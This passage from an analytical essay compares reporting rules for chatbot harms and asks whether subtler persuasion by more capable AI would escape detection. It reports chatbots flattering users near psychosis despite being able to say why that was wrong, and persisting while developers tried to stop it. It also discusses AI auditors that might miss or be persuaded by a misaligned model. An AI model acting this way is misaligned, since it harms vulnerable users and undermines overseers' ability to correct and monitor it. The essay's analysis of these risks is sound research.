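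A simpler option would be a standard clinical code that clinicians add to a patient's record when chatbot use seems relevant to the illness. Researchers could then find these cases without searching for different spellings of "ChatGPT". The American version of the international disease classification already has activity codes for typing on a keyboard and using a hand-held device, so there is precedent for a chatbot code. The code would help only if clinicians asked patients about chatbot use, and their notes already miss most of it.

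The third proposal, which Moore and colleagues support, is to give independent researchers and health authorities access to company data. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model because it lets vetted researchers demand data from the largest online platforms and search engines.

| Objection | Registry | Clinical code | Researcher access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified reports will flood in | Reviewers grade cases and ask for dated logs | A clinician has already seen the patient | Researchers sample conversations and need no reports |
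| There is no denominator | Companies supply user numbers by model version | Admissions supply one, but not for all chatbot users | The data include all users |
| Reports expose private lives | The reporter chooses what to send, and staff remove names | The code stays in a medical record, with its usual protections | Researchers work in a restricted system and publish totals |
| Companies will avoid looking | Users and families can report without the company | Hospitals have no product to protect | Outsiders choose the question, if the law compels access |

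Under-reporting is a bigger worry for a registry of chatbot harms than a flood of reports. The FDA already handles around two million reports a year about drugs, many of them poor. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94 per cent. People who believe their delusions will probably report even less, so a registry would depend heavily on families. Someone who lives alone and grows dependent on a chatbot may have nobody to report it.

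Adjusting for the number of users only partly makes report counts comparable. If one model version has 50 reports from 10 million users and another has 50 from 100 million, the first has ten times the reporting rate, but that may be because it attracts heavier users or because news coverage prompted more reports. Researchers with access to company data could compare people with similar hours of use, which they couldn't do with registry data.

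The hardest objection to answer is that a duty that begins when a company learns of a harm rewards companies for not looking. A developer that builds a good classifier for delusions will find incidents that it must report and that plaintiffs can use as evidence, while a competitor without one has a clean record. Drug law reduces this incentive by not treating a report as an admission and by requiring companies to accept reports from anyone. Legislators could go further and require every large developer to run the same count of incidents on a fixed schedule. A company would then gain nothing by declining to look, though it could still choose a lax threshold for what its classifier flags. An auditor could test for that by running each company's classifier on the same set of donated transcripts.

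### Which rule would have helped in 2023

SB 243 would have made almost no difference to how long it took to detect delusions, and it would have recorded dependence only when a user became suicidal. The European duties might have brought a few hospital cases to a regulator, but OpenAI wasn't looking for such cases and could truthfully have said it knew of none. A clinical code might have led someone to check other hospitals for similar cases after the four early ones in Tennessee.

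A duty to forward complaints would have been more useful by the spring of 2025. In March, Sam Altman, Kashmir Hill and the FTC were all receiving odd messages, but none of them could see what the others received. If OpenAI had been required to forward the messages it received to the FTC within 15 days, the agency could have held dozens of similar accounts by mid-April, about two months before the Times article and six months before OpenAI's first count. It is doubtful that the duty would have helped in 2023 and 2024, because there may have been few complaints to forward.

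Of the possible reporting duties, a compulsory quarterly count of users who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal intent or heightened attachment would probably have done the most to speed up detection. A regulator could have written that list in 2023 without foreseeing chatbot-reinforced delusions, because the first three are standard psychiatric concerns and researchers had described attachment to Replika in 2022. Even if a chatbot had 100 million weekly users and the share showing possible psychosis or mania was a tenth of what OpenAI later reported, a 10 per cent rise in their number would have been clearly larger than chance variation.

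If GPT-4o made delusions more common soon after its release in May 2024, a compulsory count could have shown the rise in third-quarter figures by the end of that year, roughly six months before the Times article. If the rise came only in spring 2025, the second-quarter figures would have appeared after the article, and forwarded complaints would have revealed the delusions sooner than the count. The count's advantage is clearer for emotional dependence, because it could have produced a figure in 2023, about two years before OpenAI published one.

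The count would therefore have shortened the combined lag more than any of the other rules. Classifiers were cruder in 2023, so the early figures would have been rough, but even a badly calibrated count can reveal a change if the company keeps the method the same. The regulator would also have had to read the figures and ask what they meant, but in 2023 the FTC was asking OpenAI about libel and leaked payment details.

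## What the delay implies about subtler influence by more capable AI

A regulator can ask for figures on a harm only after someone has named it. Delusions and emotional dependence got names because some users ended up in hospital, in court or in the news. Several researchers worry about chatbot influence that might never get that far. Put together, their concerns make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

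1. People noticed the harms from chatbots because some cases became extreme, relatives saw a change in someone they knew, and unaffected people could serve as a comparison.
2. Influence that is mild, common and welcome may lack all three.
3. More capable AI will probably have more of this influence, and on more people.
4. Detection could therefore take longer just as the effects spread further.

The first premise fits the delusion cases well. The woman who started the r/ChatGPT thread knew what her partner had been like before. Her post drew more than 1,500 replies, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (unrelated to Hua's study of nearly the same name). Transformer's *ai psychosis stories roundup* begins its list with the man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle. But if someone's views on immigration shift slightly over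 a year, their relatives have little to notice, especially if the relatives use the same chatbot and their own views have shifted too.

### A severe harm to a few or a small shift in everyone

Scott Alexander surveyed his readers for Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* and estimated that between one person in 100,000 (on a strict definition) and one in 10,000 (on a loose one) develops "AI psychosis" each year. At the lower rate, a chatbot with 100 million users would have 1,000 cases a year.

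Suppose a second chatbot of the same size makes nobody ill but moves every user's opinion of some policy by 2 points on a 100-point scale. If opinions follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25 (invented figures), the share of users who favour the policy rises from 50 per cent to

Φ(2/25) ≈ 53.2%

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. About 3.2 million people would change sides, enough to decide a close referendum.

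| | Severe harm to one user in 100,000 | Two-point shift in every user |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1,000 a year | 100 million, of whom 3.2 million change sides |
| What relatives see | Often a dramatic change | Almost nothing |
| What reaches hospitals and courts | Some of the 1,000 cases | Nothing |
| Size of trial needed | 300,000 users for a year, for a 95% chance of seeing even one case | About 2,450 people in each of two groups |

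The last figure comes from the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, here 2/25 or 0.08 standard deviations:

n ≈ 2 × 2.8² / 0.08² ≈ 2,450

A trial of that size could detect the shift in opinion but would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including a single severe case. Severe cases would appear in hospital records and lawsuits, which would not show the shift in opinion.

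Opinion polls might show the two-point shift, but opinions move that much for many reasons, and a pollster couldn't tell how much of the change came from a chatbot. Regional statistics on psychosis are noisier, so even a real increase might not show up in them.

### How persuasive chatbots already are

In a recent study comparing AI with human persuaders, an effect of close to two points remained months after a single conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

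The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Much of the advantage seems to come from how much the AI said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

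Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the AI had raised 14.7 pence more than canvassers from each £1 people could give to charity, but it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

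These systems had instructions to persuade, so the results are better evidence of what AI can do than of what an ordinary chatbot does when someone asks about tax policy. Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each conversation added a lasting 1.9 points, ten would move someone by 19, but if each only restored what had faded since the last, ten would leave about the same 1.9 points as one. The danger from a chatbot that people consult every day depends heavily on which is closer to the truth.

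A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), examined moral judgements. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings and others with a neutral one. For acts where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 two weeks later.

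The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Extreme ratings usually move towards the middle when people rate something twice, so these would have tended to move in the same direction without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but the result needs a larger replication.

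They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since someone can recognise an attempt at persuasion and still like the persuader. Asking people directly may not help much either. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities* describes a survey in which 61.3 per cent of AI users said they had complete or a lot of control over their conversations. A user whose opinions had changed without their noticing would presumably say the same. Sharma and colleagues found that users' ratings of conversations are no more reliable.

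### Two warnings about what people would miss

In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) class reinforced delusions and gradual changes of opinion together as epistemic effects. They argue that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation within one. Most safety tests look at a single session, and companies hold most of the data on real long-term use.

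*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., January 2025) raised a broader version of this concern before the wave of delusion cases. It argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI trying to seize power. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did most of that work, governments would have less reason to listen. Redistributing the wealth from AI might protect people's incomes, but it would make them more dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

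According to the paper, people would "not necessarily" notice their loss of influence, which economic growth could hide. The paper compares human culture in such a future to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce richer art than ever but have little power within modern states. It argues that societies need time to develop cultural "antibodies" against new risks, and that faster cultural change would leave less time. It adds that the loss is hard to measure because researchers often have no outside reference point.

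The delusion cases show how people learn to recognise harmful influence from a chatbot, though they offer little evidence that governments will stop listening to citizens. James, who had spent $900 trying to free ChatGPT, recognised himself in an article about Allan Brooks. He could do so because Brooks's story was dramatic and a reporter told it. If a chatbot shifted someone's opinion by two points, a reporter would have no such story to tell.

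*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters for the loss of economic and political influence, but much less for small changes of opinion, which existing chatbots can produce.

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* stresses that chatbots in the delusion cases could explain why flattering someone close to psychosis was wrong but did it anyway, and continued for months while their developers tried to stop them. It compares them to a man called John who knows that flattery harms his fragile friends but flatters them regardless, and says that nobody should give John a great deal of power, even if most people find him pleasant company. The supplement expressly does not argue that small harms now mean larger ones later.

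As of August 2025, it expected companies to suppress this behaviour eventually without removing its cause, so that new problems would keep appearing. The first part has held up fairly well, since GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in only 1.2 per cent of the replayed conversations in DelusionEval. The second part is harder to assess, because OpenAI could have fixed the cause or only the symptom, and researchers would have to look for problems outside the existing tests to find out which. If developers mainly train away the failures that people complain about, the remaining failures will tend to be ones nobody has noticed.

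### Reasons to doubt the inference

The chatbots of 2025 were not trying to hide their effects. ChatGPT told users to write to reporters, which is how Kashmir Hill found many of her cases. The supplement says the models did not seem strategic about causing psychosis. The LessWrong post *a simple model of ai psychosis* says its writer once believed that AIs were deliberately pushing users into such states but now finds that idea unnecessary. A commenter on another post, *folie a machine llms and epistemic capture*, argued that recurring themes may show only that language models resemble one another and that some of their heavy users do too.

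This is a good reason not to treat the delusion cases as evidence of scheming. It is less reassuring about detection, because recognition took up to 31 months even though the problem was easy to see in the chatbots' replies.

Developers also measured the problem fairly quickly once it had a name. OpenAI published its count four and a half months after the Times article, and Anthropic's study followed three months later. Both now have classifiers and methods they lacked in 2024, so a second harm of the same kind should take less time to count. But both companies were counting things that reporters and psychiatrists had already described.

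Emotional dependence complicates the argument. It is usually milder than a delusion and probably more common, yet researchers described it earlier, perhaps partly because dependent users could feel their distress and write about it. So severity can't be the only thing that determines how soon people notice a harm. But a small change of opinion causes no such distress, because the person thinks the new opinion is right.

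Two harms are very thin evidence for a trend, especially since they often affected the same people and involved similar products over a few years. The detection delay ranges from weeks to years depending on the dates chosen, so nobody can sensibly extrapolate from it to AI systems that don't exist yet.

Mild influence may also be good for people. *Just the Facts* (2026) studies conversations in which an AI uses reasons and evidence to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. One experiment includes a control conversation about an irrelevant topic, to check that beliefs don't just drift back towards the average. Researchers would need a similar comparison to show that a chatbot had made people's beliefs worse. If several chatbots pushed people in different directions, some of their effects might cancel out, but they could also divide people further.

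More capable models could also help to detect influence. Claude has already rated more than a million conversations for Anthropic, far more than people could have read. Gemini helped Brooks by assessing his theory afresh. But according to the supplement, Times journalists found that Gemini could also slide into delusional replies. A model that audits conversations may share the blind spots of the model it checks, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a misaligned AI could persuade its human auditors. Researchers could test an auditing model on conversations from people whose change of opinion they had already measured.

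### What would have to be measured

People who expect detection to take longer and people who doubt it could agree on most of these facts. They disagree mainly about whether anyone will follow users over time, keep an unexposed comparison group, and look for effects that nobody has named yet.

Few persuasion studies follow up with participants after several months. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured the beliefs of 1,035 people immediately after manipulative conversations, so it can't show whether the changes lasted. *Talk2AI* (2026) is more useful for studying gradual change because it followed 770 Italian adults through four waves of conversations, recording more than 30,000 turns. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends recording changes in a belief's strength as well as reversals. In the two-point example, a researcher who counted only reversals would miss about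 97 of every 100 people affected.

As chatbots spread, a comparison group becomes harder to find. People who still avoid them will be unusual, and will hear chatbots' arguments from friends. If non-users picked up half of the two-point shift, the measurable difference would shrink to one point and the trial would need four times as many people. Asking users to stop for two weeks wouldn't help, because they would keep most of the opinions they had formed over the previous year. Developers could instead give a new feature to randomly chosen users several months before everyone else, and survey both groups. This would measure the feature's effect, but not any influence that all versions share.

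Effects that no one has named yet are the hardest to detect. Mitchell and colleagues note that simulated users can't reveal risks that are missing from a model's training data. They suggest searching long conversations for points where a user's behaviour suddenly changes. This might well catch a delusional spiral, but it would probably miss a slow, steady drift.

A survey can cover a wide range of opinions without anyone predicting which will change. Testing 50 opinions requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, so each group needs about 5,300 people instead of 2,450. Paying all 10,600 or so participants £12 an hour, roughly what Hackenburg's participants received, for two half-hour surveys a year apart would cost about £127,000. It would be harder to find that many people willing to go without chatbots for a year if randomly assigned to do so.
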